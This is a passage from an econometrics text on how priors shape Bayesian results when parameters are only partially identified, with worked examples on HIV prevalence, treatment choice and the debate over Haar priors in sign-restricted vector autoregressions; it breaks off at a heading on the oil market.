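A weakly identified parameter can look unidentified in any sample of realistic size. Suppose the two analysts already know that a + b = 3, and a second instrument now records (a − b)/100 plus noise with variance 1. The parameter a is now point identified. If a is 2 and the readings average exactly 0.01, their expected value, the analysts' probabilities that a exceeds 1 change as follows.

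| Readings from the second instrument | First analyst | Second analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 94% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

After 1,000 readings, the analysts still disagree about whether a is probably greater than 1, and most of that disagreement comes from their priors. An instrument that recorded a tenth of a − b would need only a hundredth as many readings to have the same effect.

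A prior that puts very little weight near the truth can also delay agreement when the data are informative. In QuantEcon's simulations, agreement was slowest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, a range where one person's prior had almost no weight. That person needed far more flips than usual to catch up, even though each flip was direct evidence about the coin.

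## Replacing a single unrevisable prior with a set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis reports the range of answers over a set of priors. In Giacomini and Kitagawa's version, the analyst chooses one prior for φ, which the data will revise, and allows every conditional prior given φ that puts all its probability on the identified set. The analyst then updates each resulting prior by Bayes' rule and reports how far the posteriors differ.

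### Lower and upper probabilities

Suppose the question is whether θ lies in some set of values D. Write IS(φ) for the identified set at φ. If IS(φ) lies entirely inside D, every allowed conditional prior gives D a probability of one. If IS(φ) lies entirely outside D, they all give it zero. If IS(φ) is partly inside, one allowed prior puts all its weight inside D and another puts all its weight outside. Averaging over the posterior of φ gives the smallest and largest posterior probabilities of D:

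lower probability of D = P(IS(φ) is contained in D | y)

upper probability of D = P(IS(φ) overlaps D | y)

Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that these bounds are exact and that some conditional prior produces every value between them.

For the HIV survey, Kline and Tamer's method gave bounds of this kind on the probability that prevalence exceeds 6%. The lower probability is 78%, and the upper probability is almost 100%. Anyone who accepts the flat prior on the three identified probabilities should therefore be at least 78% sure that prevalence exceeds 6%, whatever they believe about the 36 people with missing results.

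The bounds can also be useless. Suppose unlimited data have shown that the identified set for θ is the interval from 0 to 1. A uniform conditional prior gives a probability of 0.7 that θ exceeds 0.3. The set of priors gives a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, because it includes one prior that puts all its weight on 0.1 and another that puts it all on 0.9.

Once φ is known, the lower and upper probabilities of any event are each either 0 or 1. A figure in between, such as the 78%, comes entirely from uncertainty about φ.

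### From draws of φ to a report

Let ℓ(φ) and u(φ) be the lower and upper ends of the identified set for the parameter of interest. The computation needs only the posterior of φ:

1. Draw a value of φ from its posterior.
2. Check that at least one θ satisfies all of the model's assumptions at this φ. If none does, count the draw as a failure and discard it.
3. Find ℓ(φ) and u(φ), the smallest and largest values of the parameter of interest that are compatible with φ.
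4. Repeat until there are, say, 1,000 usable draws, and summarise the pairs of ends.

In the HIV survey, step 3 is a single addition. In larger models it is an optimisation problem that may have several local solutions, and a search that stops at the wrong one makes the identified set look too short. Giacomini and Kitagawa therefore start each search from several points. The share of draws that pass step 2 measures how plausible the model's assumptions are and doesn't depend on any conditional prior.

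The set of posterior means runs from the average lower end to the average upper end:

[E(ℓ(φ) | y), E(u(φ) | y)].

The conditional priors that produce the two extremes put all of their weight on one end of the identified set at every φ.

A robust credible region C with credibility α is a credible set for the identified set, in Kline and Tamer's sense:

P(IS(φ) is contained in C | y) ≥ α.

Every posterior in the set then gives C a probability of at least α. For a 90% interval with a given centre, the radius is the 90th percentile, across draws, of the distance from that centre to the farther end of the identified set. The shortest 90% interval uses the centre with the smallest radius.

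Giacomini and Kitagawa measure what a single conditional prior adds by how much it shortens the interval:

prior informativeness = 1 − (width of the credible set under that prior) / (width of the robust credible region).

The table applies these methods to the HIV survey, with a flat prior on the three identified probabilities. The single-prior rows also use a uniform prior on s, the infection rate among people with missing results.

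| | Prevalence |
| --- | --- |
| Posterior mean, single prior | 9.1% |
| Set of posterior means | 6.7% to 11.4% |
| 90% credible set, single prior | 6.4% to 11.7% |
| 90% robust credible region | 5.2% to 13.2% |

The uniform prior on s makes the 90% interval about a third shorter, so the prior's informativeness is about 33%. In the macroeconomic models that Giacomini and Kitagawa estimated, the figure was between 20% and 40%.

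The measure can be low even when the prior strongly affects the probability of a particular event. When the identified set is known to be [0, 1], the uniform prior has a 90% credible set of length 0.9 and the robust credible region has length 1, so the measure is only 10%. Yet the same prior assigned a probability of 0.7 to an event whose probability ranges from 0 to 1 across the set of priors. The measure concerns the width of an interval, so an analyst who cares about a particular event should look at its lower and upper probabilities.

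### Large samples and the role of convexity

As the sample grows, the set of posterior means converges to the true identified set if the posterior of φ concentrates on its true value and the identified set is bounded, convex and changes continuously with φ. For a single parameter, convex means that the set has no gaps.

Giacomini and Kitagawa also prove that a 90% robust credible region covers the whole true identified set in at least 90% of repeated large samples, and that the shortest such region covers it in exactly 90%. So Bayesian and frequentist intervals no longer disagree once the analyst stops choosing a single conditional prior. They also agreed in the earlier interval model when both targeted the identified set.

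The coverage result has the same limits as Kline and Tamer's. It can fail where an end of the identified set has a kink, and it holds at each fixed φ but not uniformly.

If the identified set is not convex, the set of posterior means can include values that the data rule out. In an earlier example, the observations had mean |a|, and unlimited data showed that |a| = 2, so the identified set for a contains only −2 and 2. Conditional priors can split the probability between these values in any proportion, so the posterior mean can be anywhere from −2 to 2, including 0, although the data rule out a = 0. In general, the set of posterior means converges to the convex hull of the identified set, which is the identified set with its gaps filled in. Lower and upper probabilities do not fill the gaps. In the example, the upper probability that a lies between −1 and 1 is zero.

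### When φ is a whole function

These results assume that φ has finitely many components, but in many models of choice φ is a function. For example, the probability that a firm enters a market may vary with the market's population x, and the data then identify an entry probability for every x. The model implies an inequality at each x, and the identified set contains the payoff parameters that satisfy all these inequalities.

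Researchers have often sorted x into a few bins to keep the problem finite, but this loses information. Suppose the inequality for towns of 50,000 people limits a parameter to at most 2, and the one for towns of 60,000 limits it to at most 4. If a bin mixes the two kinds of town equally and averages their inequalities, the upper limit becomes 3 instead of 2.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (August 2026) puts a prior directly on the choice probabilities as functions of x, instead of using bins. The prior uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions and can favour smooth ones. With more than two options, the method splits the choice into a series of yes-or-no steps (option 1 or not, then option 2 or not, and so on) and gives each step its own function. Each posterior draw of these functions yields an identified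 set, so the draws together form a posterior for the set without any conditional prior.

Diaconis and Freedman showed that a reasonable-looking prior on a function, which has infinitely many components, can produce a posterior that does not concentrate on the truth. For the priors used here, the posterior provably concentrates on the true identified set when the model is correct. If the model is wrong, there may be no parameter value that satisfies every inequality, which leaves the identified set empty. In large samples, the posterior probability that the set is empty detects this. That check is useful in applied work because a wrong model can produce a short identified set that looks like precise knowledge.

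### Leaving out the absurd priors

The upper end of the range of means for HIV prevalence, 11.4%, requires a prior that assigns probability 1 to everyone with a missing result being infected, which nobody believes. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, make the inclusion of such priors their main objection to allowing every conditional prior. The full set gives a prior concentrated on an extreme value the same standing as a sensible one. Using the full set also means leaving out what the analyst knows from other sources.

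Their example is the labour market, where data on wages and employment alone don't identify how strongly the supply of labour responds to wages. Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton used earlier studies to build a prior that gives a 90% probability that a 1% rise in wages increases the supply of labour by between 0.1% and 2.2%. An analyst who uses the full set of priors leaves out the evidence from those studies. Using a single prior includes that evidence, but the analyst must then choose an exact shape for the prior, which the studies may not support.

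Giacomini and colleagues propose a compromise. The analyst names a benchmark conditional prior π* and a radius λ, and allows every conditional prior π whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the benchmark is at most λ:

∫ ln[π(θ | φ) / π*(θ | φ)] π(θ | φ) dθ ≤ λ.

The divergence is zero when the two priors are the same, and it grows as π puts more weight where π* puts little. It is infinite if π gives positive probability to an event to which π* gives zero probability. A continuous benchmark therefore excludes priors that put all their weight on one point.

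In this neighbourhood, the prior that maximizes the average of a function f(θ) is the benchmark density multiplied by exp(f(θ)/κ) and rescaled to integrate to one, with κ chosen so that the divergence equals λ. Replacing f with −f gives the prior that minimizes the average. For the probability that θ exceeds 0.3, this amounts to multiplying the density above 0.3 by a constant and rescaling.

The next table shows the results when the identified set is known to be [0, 1] and the benchmark is uniform.

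| Radius λ | Probability that θ exceeds 0.3 | Mean of θ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.04 to 1 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Giacomini and colleagues acknowledge that the radius λ has no natural scale, and they suggest choosing it by working backwards from something the analyst can judge. An analyst willing to say only that the mean of θ is between 0.37 and 0.63 would use λ = 0.1 and report a probability between 0.49 and 0.89. The data can't correct a bad choice of λ or of the benchmark.

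All priors in the neighbourhood share the same prior on φ, so they predict the data equally well. If the prior on φ could vary too, the most extreme posterior might come from a prior that predicted the data badly, and a wide range of posteriors would no longer show that the data are uninformative about θ.

*Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) reviews this approach and others, including a mixture that may be easier to explain. The analyst gives the benchmark prior a weight of, say, 80% and lets the remaining 20% be any prior. In the example, the probability that θ exceeds 0.3 is then between 0.56 and 0.76.

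#### The case for one carefully argued prior

Sometimes the analyst has evidence about the unidentified direction. Suppose an earlier survey in the same region had traced the people whose HIV results were missing and found about 12.5% of them infected. A prior for s centred on that figure would put prevalence near 7.3%. Means under the full set of priors would still range up to 11.4%, because the set ignores the earlier survey. Evidence from other sources enters a Bayesian analysis through the conditional prior, and the fact that the present data can't revise that prior is no reason to leave the evidence out.

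Giacomini and Kitagawa say they make no normative argument for using one prior or many. They recommend reporting the robust results alongside or instead of the usual ones, and point out that even an analyst with a credible prior has readers with other priors. This seems right, because a reader who sees 7.3% next to a range from 6.7% to 11.4% knows how much the result depends on the earlier survey and can decide whether to trust that survey.

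### Choosing an action

A range of posteriors doesn't determine which action to take. In *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023) find each action's worst loss over the identified set for each φ. They then average these losses over the posterior of φ and choose the action with the lowest average. This requires a prior for φ but no conditional prior.

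Suppose an official must decide whether to offer a treatment whose average effect θ could be positive or negative. The loss is regret, which is the benefit lost by not choosing the better action. If the identified set runs from −1 to 3, offering the treatment risks a regret of 1 and withholding it risks a regret of 3, so the official should offer it. When φ is uncertain, the rule is to offer the treatment if

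E[max(u(φ), 0) | y] ≥ E[max(−ℓ(φ), 0) | y].

A simpler rule would treat the best estimate of φ as the true value, which can lead to a different decision. Christensen and colleagues consider whether to offer job training to young German men, using 14 randomised trials from several countries. They assume that the effect in Germany differs from the effect in each trial by at most a constant times the measured difference between the two populations. Each trial then gives a lower and an upper limit on the German effect, and the identified set runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit.

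Two trials almost tied for the highest lower limit, an American one at −0.319 and a Brazilian one at −0.330, while the average standard error across the trials was 0.034. The plug-in rule uses −0.319, and the resulting decision is against training. Averaging over the posterior allows for the chance that either true limit is higher than its estimate. If both estimates had the average standard error, the expected value of the larger limit would be about −0.305. A shift like this made the worst case for training mild enough to reverse that decision. For young German women there was no close tie, and both rules led to a decision in favour of training.

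Christensen and colleagues prove that plug-in rules can do worse in large samples when ties like this make the bounds kinked. Their criterion averages performance over the possible true values near φ₀, so their rule may not do better at every one. The example also depends on the constant that links the populations. An earlier analysis had set it at 0.025, and they raised it to 0.25 because otherwise no effect was compatible with all the trials.

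The choice of regret over worst-case welfare also matters. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye show in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that, in a general class of treatment problems, an official who maximises worst-case welfare can do no better than ignore all data. In the simplest case, this is because never offering the treatment guarantees a change of zero, while any rule that sometimes offers it could do harm if the true effect is negative. Regret also includes the benefits lost by not treating.

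### Plans made before and after seeing the data

With a single prior, it makes no difference whether the analyst chooses a complete plan in advance or waits for the data and then chooses the best action, but with a set of priors it can. Statisticians call the first approach Gamma-minimax and the second conditional Gamma-minimax. In their review, Giacomini and colleagues note that the second is much easier to compute because it involves only one action at a time.

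Suppose a policy is worth θ + 1 if the government approves it and 0 otherwise. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability. The effect θ is between 1 and 3 in good conditions and between −3 and −1 in bad ones. A test identifies the conditions correctly 70% of the time. The government also knows that the average effect over both conditions is zero. So if the mean effect is m in good conditions, it is −m in bad ones, where m is between 1 and 3.

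Before the test, the best plan is to approve the policy whatever the result, because the expected value of doing so is 1 for every m. Approving only after a good result can have an expected value as low as 0.7.

If the result is bad, the expected effect is 0.3m − 0.7m = −0.4m, which is −1.2 if m is 3. The policy is then worth −0.2 in the worst case, so the government rejects it and abandons its plan. The government would even prefer not to have the test, because approving the policy without it guarantees an expected value of 1. With the test, the worst case is worth 1.4 after a good result and the government gets 0 after a bad one, for an average of 0.7.

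Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, traces such conflicts to two ways that waiting changes the set of beliefs. One is that the worst case can combine priors in a way the original set excluded. The worst case has m = 1 after a good result and m = 3 after a bad one. Together these imply an average effect of −0.4, although the government knows the average is zero.

Lim proves that this first change is absent if and only if the set of priors combines one prior on φ with a set of conditional priors chosen separately for each φ. Giacomini and Kitagawa's full set has this form, and so do neighbourhoods around a benchmark conditional prior. A neighbourhood around the joint prior of θ and φ generally doesn't. Neither does the government's set, because knowing the average effect ties the good conditions to the bad ones. Lim concludes that analysts should choose after seeing the data only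 when their set has the required form. When it does, a more informative test never lowers the value of the decision.

If the government didn't know the average effect, its set of priors would have this form. Its best plan before the test would be to approve only after a good result. That plan would be worth 0.4 in the worst case, and the government would still want to follow it after seeing the result.

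The other change can cause a conflict even when the set has the right form. Suppose the identified set for θ is [−1, 1]. One action yields θ, another yields −θ, and a safe action yields −0.5. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two has an expected value of zero whatever θ is, so before the toss it beats the safe action. After the toss, the chosen action could yield −1, so the safe action has the better worst case. The preference reverses because the worst-case value of θ now depends on how the coin landed, even though the coin has nothing to do with θ.

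Lim regards this as genuine caution, since no data could show that θ and the coin are unrelated within the identified set. That description is generous when the data are the analyst's own coin toss. Christensen and colleagues' rule is applied after the data arrive, so an analyst following it would incur the 0.5. Someone who judges whole plans in advance may prefer to randomise. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when partial identification is severe enough, every rule that minimises worst-case regret sometimes randomises.

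## Measuring how much of a posterior came from the prior

The bounds over all conditional priors show how far the prior could have moved an answer, but they take a lot of work to compute in a large model. Several checks are quicker, but each can miss an unidentified direction or misstate how much it matters.

### Curvature of the likelihood

The information matrix measures how sharply the log likelihood curves around a parameter value. If moving θ in some direction leaves the likelihood the same, the curvature in that direction is zero, and the direction belongs to the matrix's null space. In the earlier example, where n observations identify only the sum a + b, all four entries of the matrix equal n. Multiplying it by the vector (1, −1) gives zero, because raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the likelihood. This check shows which direction the data don't identify,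 and it doesn't involve the prior.

*On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models* (Koop, Pesaran and Smith, 2011) reviews checks of this kind for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which describe a whole economy in which households and firms plan ahead. The parameters affect the data through equations so complicated that identification is hard to work out by hand. A related check is whether the derivatives of φ with respect to θ have full rank, so that every small change in θ changes φ.

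Both checks describe the model only near the value of θ at which the analyst computes them. If the observations have mean |a|, the information at a = 2 is n and the null space is empty, although a = −2 fits just as well. The checks can also give false alarms. If the mean is a³, the curvature at a = 0 is zero, yet no two values of a predict the same data. Koop and colleagues mention work by Iskrev that repeats the rank check at a million draws from a prior, which helps with false alarms but not with detecting distant values that fit equally well.

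The null space also gives a direction but not how far the parameters can move along it. In the HIV survey, it contains the shift of probability from uninfected to infected among people with missing results, whether 36 results are missing or 360. But the identified set for prevalence is ten times as long when 360 are missing.

### Comparing the posterior with the prior

A visible difference between a parameter's prior and posterior is not a reliable sign that the data were informative about it, because an unidentified parameter's posterior can also differ greatly from its prior, as the distribution of a showed. Applied researchers often plot the two together and treat a difference as such a sign, and Koop and colleagues quote several well-known macroeconomic papers that do this. The posterior is certain to equal the prior only if the unidentified parameter is independent of the identified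 ones under the prior and its possible range doesn't depend on them.

The second condition can fail even when the analyst chooses independent priors. One of their examples is a three-equation model of interest rates, output and inflation in which the discount factor, the weight people put on the future, never enters the likelihood. But the model has a unique stable solution only for certain combinations of the discount factor and the other parameters. When the data change beliefs about the other parameters, they also change which discount factors are allowed, so the posterior for the discount factor changes too.

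Koop and colleagues follow Poirier in proposing a better comparison, which uses the updating formula. Split the parameters into θ₂, which is identified, and θ₁, which may not be. If θ₁ doesn't enter the likelihood, the formula gives

p(θ₁ | y) = E[p(θ₁ | θ₂) | y].

Any gap between the two sides beyond simulation error means that the data are informative about θ₁ itself. But the analyst must already know that θ₂ is identified. Suppose someone tests a in the earlier example with b as θ₂. The priors on a and b are independent, so the right-hand side is the prior, N(0, 1). With unlimited data and a sum of 3, the left-hand side is N(1.5, 0.5). The gap wrongly suggests that a is identified. With the sum as θ₂, the two sides agree exactly.

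### Watching the precision as data grow

Their other proposal avoids this problem. The analyst generates artificial data sets of increasing size from known parameter values, fits the model to each, and records every parameter's posterior precision (one divided by its posterior variance). The precision eventually grows in proportion to the sample size if the parameter is identified, and grows more slowly or stops growing if it is not.

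| Observations | Precision of a + b | Precision of a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 100.5 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000.5 | 2.00 |

The two columns are identical after one observation, so a single fit would not distinguish them. Chadha and Shibayama (2018), in *Bayesian Estimation of DSGE models*, apply the method to a standard model of the US economy and point out that it needs no extra programming, because the analyst already has the code to fit the model.

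The method can detect problems that the information matrix misses. In the example with mean |a|, unlimited data leave a 98% chance that a is +2 and a 2% chance that it is −2, so the precision of a levels off at about 3.5.

But it can't easily separate weak identification from none. With the second instrument from the earlier example, which recorded (a − b)/100, the precision of a after n readings is 2 + 0.0004n. That is only 2.4 after 1,000 readings but 42 after 100,000, so an analyst who stopped at 1,000 might well conclude that a is unidentified. For someone with 1,000 real readings, the distinction hardly matters, because the prior dominates either way.

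### Changing the prior

The most direct way to test a prior's influence is to change the prior. Power-scaling does this by raising the prior density to a power α near 1. Values of α below 1 weaken the prior, and values above 1 strengthen it. Instead of refitting the model, the analyst can weight each existing posterior draw by π(θ)^(α−1).

With unlimited data and a sum of 3, scaling the prior on a alone by α = 0.8 moves the posterior mean of a from 1.5 to 1.67. Scaling the priors on a and b together changes only the posterior variance. The mean stays at 1.5 for every α because the ratio of the prior variances stays the same. An analyst who scaled the whole prior and looked only at the mean would conclude that the prior has no influence, even though the prior alone determines how the sum is split between a and b.

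Power-scaling cannot detect the influence of a uniform prior, because a constant density raised to any power is still constant. It would show no sensitivity to the uniform prior on s, the infection rate among people with missing HIV results, even though no data from the survey can revise that prior.

Scaling the likelihood is also useful. In the a + b example with 100 observations, squaring the likelihood has the same effect as doubling the sample. The posterior variance of a + b halves, while that of a barely changes, from 0.502 to 0.501. If a parameter's posterior responds to changes in the prior but not in the likelihood, more data won't help estimate that parameter.

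A cleaner experiment changes the conditional prior but keeps the prior on φ. For example, a and b can have prior variances of 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 1, since the variance of their sum is still 2. The fit to past data and all predictions of future data stay the same, but the limiting mean of a falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the probability that a exceeds 1 falls from 76% to 34%. Swapping the two variances raises that probability to 98%.

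The analyst can reuse the posterior draws of φ and redraw θ from the new conditional prior. This is safer than reweighting old draws of θ, which works badly if few of them lie where the new prior is concentrated. However, the experiment covers only the alternatives the analyst tries, whereas the robust bounds cover all of them.

### When the approximation hides the problem

All of these checks except the information matrix assume that the software computes the posterior accurately. Analysts often have to approximate the posterior in large models, and a popular approximation fails in the situation that the checks should detect.

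A mean-field approximation replaces the joint posterior with a product of independent distributions, one for each parameter. The software usually chooses the product with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior. This divergence heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none.

In the a + b example with 100 observations, the posterior is a long, thin ridge along which a rises as b falls. If an approximation treats a and b as independent and gives both wide distributions, most of its probability lies off the ridge. The best independent approximation is therefore narrow enough to fit inside the ridge, and its variance for a is the variance a would have if b were known. The next table compares the posterior with this approximation when both prior variances are 1.

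| Variance of | True posterior | Mean-field approximation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| a + b | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| a − b | 2 | 0.02 |

The exact values for a are 101/201 and 1/101. If the sample mean is 3, the true 90% credible interval for a runs from 0.33 to 2.66, and the approximate one from 1.33 to 1.66. The approximation overstates the uncertainty in the direction the data identify and understates it a hundredfold in the direction they don't.

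Under the mean-field approximation, a would also pass the precision check, because its precision is n + 1, which grows in proportion to the sample, as it should for an identified parameter. But the approximate posterior mean is correct here, so changing the prior still exposes the problem. With prior variances of 1 and 4, the mean of a moves from 1.49 to 0.60, about nine of the approximation's standard deviations.

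Simulation methods that eventually converge to the exact posterior can also mislead if they are stopped too early. A Gibbs sampler draws *a* given the current *b*, then *b* given the new *a*, and repeats. Each step along the ridge is short, so the sampler needs about 100 rounds to produce the equivalent of one independent draw with 100 observations, and about 10,000 rounds with 10,000 observations. A run that is too short explores only part of the ridge and makes *a* look better identified than it is.

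### A long dispute over rotations

The best-documented argument about prior influence concerns structural vector autoregressions, the models of several economic series that earlier provided the example of US wages and employment. Write yₜ for the values of the series in period t and xₜ for their past values. Then

yₜ = B xₜ + uₜ, with uₜ = S Q εₜ.

Here uₜ is the part of yₜ that past values don't predict, and εₜ contains the underlying shocks, such as changes in supply, demand or monetary policy. The shocks are independent and normal with variance 1. The matrix S is a triangular square root of Σ, the covariance matrix of uₜ, so that SS′ = Σ. Q is a rotation matrix (strictly, an orthonormal one, which may also include a reflection), so QQ′ is the identity matrix. The covariance of uₜ is therefore

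S Q Q′ S′ = S S′ = Σ,

whatever Q is. The reduced-form parameter φ consists of B and Σ, and the likelihood doesn't depend on Q. But Q determines how much each shock moves each series. Economists call these effects impulse responses, and they are usually the point of the analysis.

Sign restrictions narrow the choice of rotation Q. An economist might assume, for example, that a demand shock moves price and quantity in the same direction and a supply shock moves them in opposite directions. Many rotations usually still satisfy the restrictions, and the conventional approach gives Q a uniform prior, known as the Haar prior. To draw from it, the software fills a matrix with independent standard normal numbers, splits it into a rotation and a triangular matrix, and keeps the rotation. It then discards the rotation if it violates the restrictions.

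#### What a uniform prior on rotations implies

In *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information* (2015), Baumeister and Hamilton objected that this procedure puts informative priors on the impulse responses, and that the influence of these priors does not vanish in large samples. They wrote that users may only be producing "draws from a prior distribution that they never even acknowledged assuming".

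To illustrate the objection, suppose a model has two series, price and quantity, and unlimited data show that their unpredicted parts are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. A demand shock then raises price by cos θ and quantity by sin θ, where θ is an angle between 0 and 90 degrees that the data do not determine. The Haar prior makes all angles in this range equally likely. The response of quantity can be anything from 0 to 1, but the prior puts a 29% probability on values above 0.9, where a uniform distribution would put 10%. The price elasticity of supply is sin θ / cos θ. It has a heavy-tailed distribution related to the Cauchy and a 6% chance of exceeding 10.

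The shape of the prior also depends on how many series the analyst includes. Without sign restrictions, the probability that a response, positive or negative, exceeds 90% of its largest possible size is 29% with two series, 10% with three and 0.6% with six. Adding a fourth series to a model would change the prior on the first three, even though the analyst has learned nothing about them.

Baumeister and Hamilton want researchers to state their prior beliefs about structural quantities openly and defend them, as they did with earlier estimates of how labour supply responds to wages. Mark Watson made a similar criticism of the Haar prior in 2020.

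### The defence from narrow identified sets

In *When Is the Use of Gaussian-inverse Wishart-Haar Priors Appropriate?*, Inoue and Kilian (2024) accept that the data never revise the Haar prior but argue that its importance has been exaggerated. If the identified set is short enough, it doesn't matter much how the prior distributes probability within it.

They measure this with the largest possible error of the posterior mean, which is the distance from the mean to the farther end of the estimated identified set (the Hausdorff distance between the mean and the set). This distance has the same units as the impulse response, so an economist can judge whether it is large. It is always between half the set's width and its full width.

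Their first application uses a model from a 2018 paper by Baumeister and Hamilton, with quarterly US data on inflation, the federal funds rate and the output gap (the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain). They estimate the immediate response of the output gap to an unexpected rise of 0.25 percentage points in the policy rate. The narrative restrictions, which add information about particular episodes, fix the sign of the monetary policy shock in six quarters between 1988 and 2002.

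| Restrictions | Identified set (percentage points) | Width | Posterior mean | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.482 to 0.482 | 0.964 | −0.005 | 0.487 |
| Signs of immediate responses | −0.394 to 0 | 0.394 | −0.111 | 0.283 |
| Signs and narrative | −0.089 to 0 | 0.089 | −0.030 | 0.059 |

Inoue and Kilian acknowledge that the first row supports the critics, but point out that nobody would estimate the effects of monetary policy without any restrictions. In the last row, the remaining error is tiny compared with the output gap, which moves between about −3.5% and 3.5%. Inoue and Kilian conclude that whether the fall is 0.03 or 0.09 doesn't matter for policy.

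That is reasonable for a central bank deciding whether a rate rise will cause a slump this quarter. For other purposes, the prior still matters a great deal. The largest possible error is twice the estimate, so the true response could be zero or three times as large as reported. The 68% credible interval is 0.033 wide under the Haar prior, and the robust one is 0.109 wide. The prior has therefore removed about 70% of the robust interval's width, which is Giacomini and Kitagawa's measure of prior informativeness. Without restrictions, the same calculation gives 36%. Adding the restrictions reduced the prior's effect in percentage points but increased it as a share of the remaining uncertainty.

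#### Whether output falls

A short identified set is less reassuring when the question is about a parameter's sign. Inoue and Kilian illustrate this with a simplified model of Watson's, in which a parameter lies between two means estimated from data. If the estimates are −0.05 and 0.05, the posterior mean is off by at most 0.16 with 100 observations and 0.1 with unlimited data, whatever the conditional prior. But the posterior probability that the parameter is positive ranges from 23% to 77% with 10 observations, from 19% to 81% with 100, and from 0 to 100% with unlimited data. More data widen the range because they make it certain that zero lies inside the set.

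The same thing happens in Uhlig's 2005 model. It assumes that a monetary tightening raises the federal funds rate and lowers prices and bank reserves for six months, and it leaves the response of GDP unrestricted. Juan Antolín-Díaz and Juan Rubio-Ramírez later added narrative restrictions on the sign and importance of the policy shock in selected months. The table shows the range of posterior probabilities that GDP falls.

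| Months after the tightening | Uhlig's restrictions | With narrative restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0% to 100% | 1% to 98% |
| 24 | 0% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 36 | 1% to 100% | 62% to 100% |
| 48 | 3% to 100% | 59% to 100% |
| 60 | 6% to 99% | 57% to 99% |

Under Uhlig's restrictions alone, a researcher could report almost any probability of a fall in GDP by choosing a suitable prior on rotations. With the narrative restrictions, a fall is more likely than not from two years onwards under every conditional prior.

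The question remains open at one year because the identified set extends to both sides of zero. The two-year set is slightly longer (0.24 points, compared with 0.21), but it lies entirely below zero, from −0.31 to −0.07.

Narrative restrictions aren't always necessary. A model of gasoline prices with only seven sign restrictions and two restrictions that set a response to zero puts the immediate response of the real gasoline price to a shock between 3.87% and 4.40%. This set is 0.52 percentage points wide, more than twice as wide as the GDP sets above, but the prior hardly matters because the response is so large. At $3 a gallon, the largest possible error is about one cent.

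### The defence from joint uniformity

Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2025), in *Uniform Priors for Impulse Responses*, dispute the claim that the Haar prior is informative in some arbitrary way. They prove that it is the only prior on rotations that gives a uniform joint distribution over the identified set for the whole vector of impulse responses.

This is consistent with Baumeister and Hamilton's result. In the price and quantity example, the two responses to a demand shock, cos θ and sin θ, are the coordinates of a point on a quarter circle. The Haar prior spreads probability evenly along the arc. But near the top of the arc, where the quantity response is close to 1, a long stretch of arc corresponds to a small range of quantity responses. The prior is therefore uniform over the pair of responses but not over each response separately.

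Arias and colleagues argue for looking at the joint distribution because economists usually care about how several responses move together. That is a good reason to prefer the Haar prior to another arbitrary choice, but it isn't evidence about the true rotation. Uniformity also depends on the choice of quantities, as it does for flat priors in general. In the 2023 draft of the paper, Arias and colleagues show how to construct a uniform joint prior for other sets of quantities, such as elasticities, and note that doing so may require a non-uniform prior on rotations.

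Arias and colleagues also argue that the critics look at the wrong prior. Baumeister and Hamilton, and Watson, fixed B and Σ and examined the distribution of impulse responses that the Haar prior then implies. But researchers are also uncertain about B and Σ, and averaging over that uncertainty gives a very different prior. In Watson's application to US data, they found that the 68% prior interval for one response of the real interest rate to monetary policy was 0 to 0.05, and the 68% posterior interval was 0.06 to 0.32. They took differences like this as evidence that the prior doesn't drive the results.

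That inference does not follow, because learning φ alone can move the posterior away from the averaged prior. No data can revise the conditional prior, which is the distribution with B and Σ fixed. Arias and colleagues provide better evidence by applying Giacomini and Kitagawa's robust method to the same data. The robust 68% regions were clearly wider than the ordinary ones, but most responses kept their sign at some horizon for every prior on rotations. The exceptions were the responses of long-term and real interest rates to a supply shock.

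Inoue and Kilian (2025), in *The Conventional Impulse Response Prior in VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*, also recommend examining the averaged prior, which researchers can simulate before they look at the data. Researchers can use this prior if it matches their beliefs, and otherwise need to worry only when the identified set is wide. In Inoue and Kilian's examples, the priors on the immediate responses were mostly centred near zero or otherwise unobjectionable.

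Simulating the averaged prior is worth doing, but it can't show how the prior will behave once φ is known. The two analysts in the earlier example had the same prior on a and still disagreed about it in the end.

In *Inference Based on Scale, Label, and Economic Restrictions* (July 2026), Arias, Rubio-Ramirez and Waggoner reply to Baumeister and Hamilton's 2018 paper, which they say called nearly 100 prominent studies into question. They trace the lopsided prior in that paper to an unacknowledged sign restriction, and show that the Haar prior gives each individual response a symmetric distribution once φ is fixed. This removes the objection that the prior favours one sign, but the data still can't change how much probability the prior puts on large and small responses. *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026) avoids sign restrictions altogether, citing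 Baumeister and Hamilton's criticism.

### The oil market

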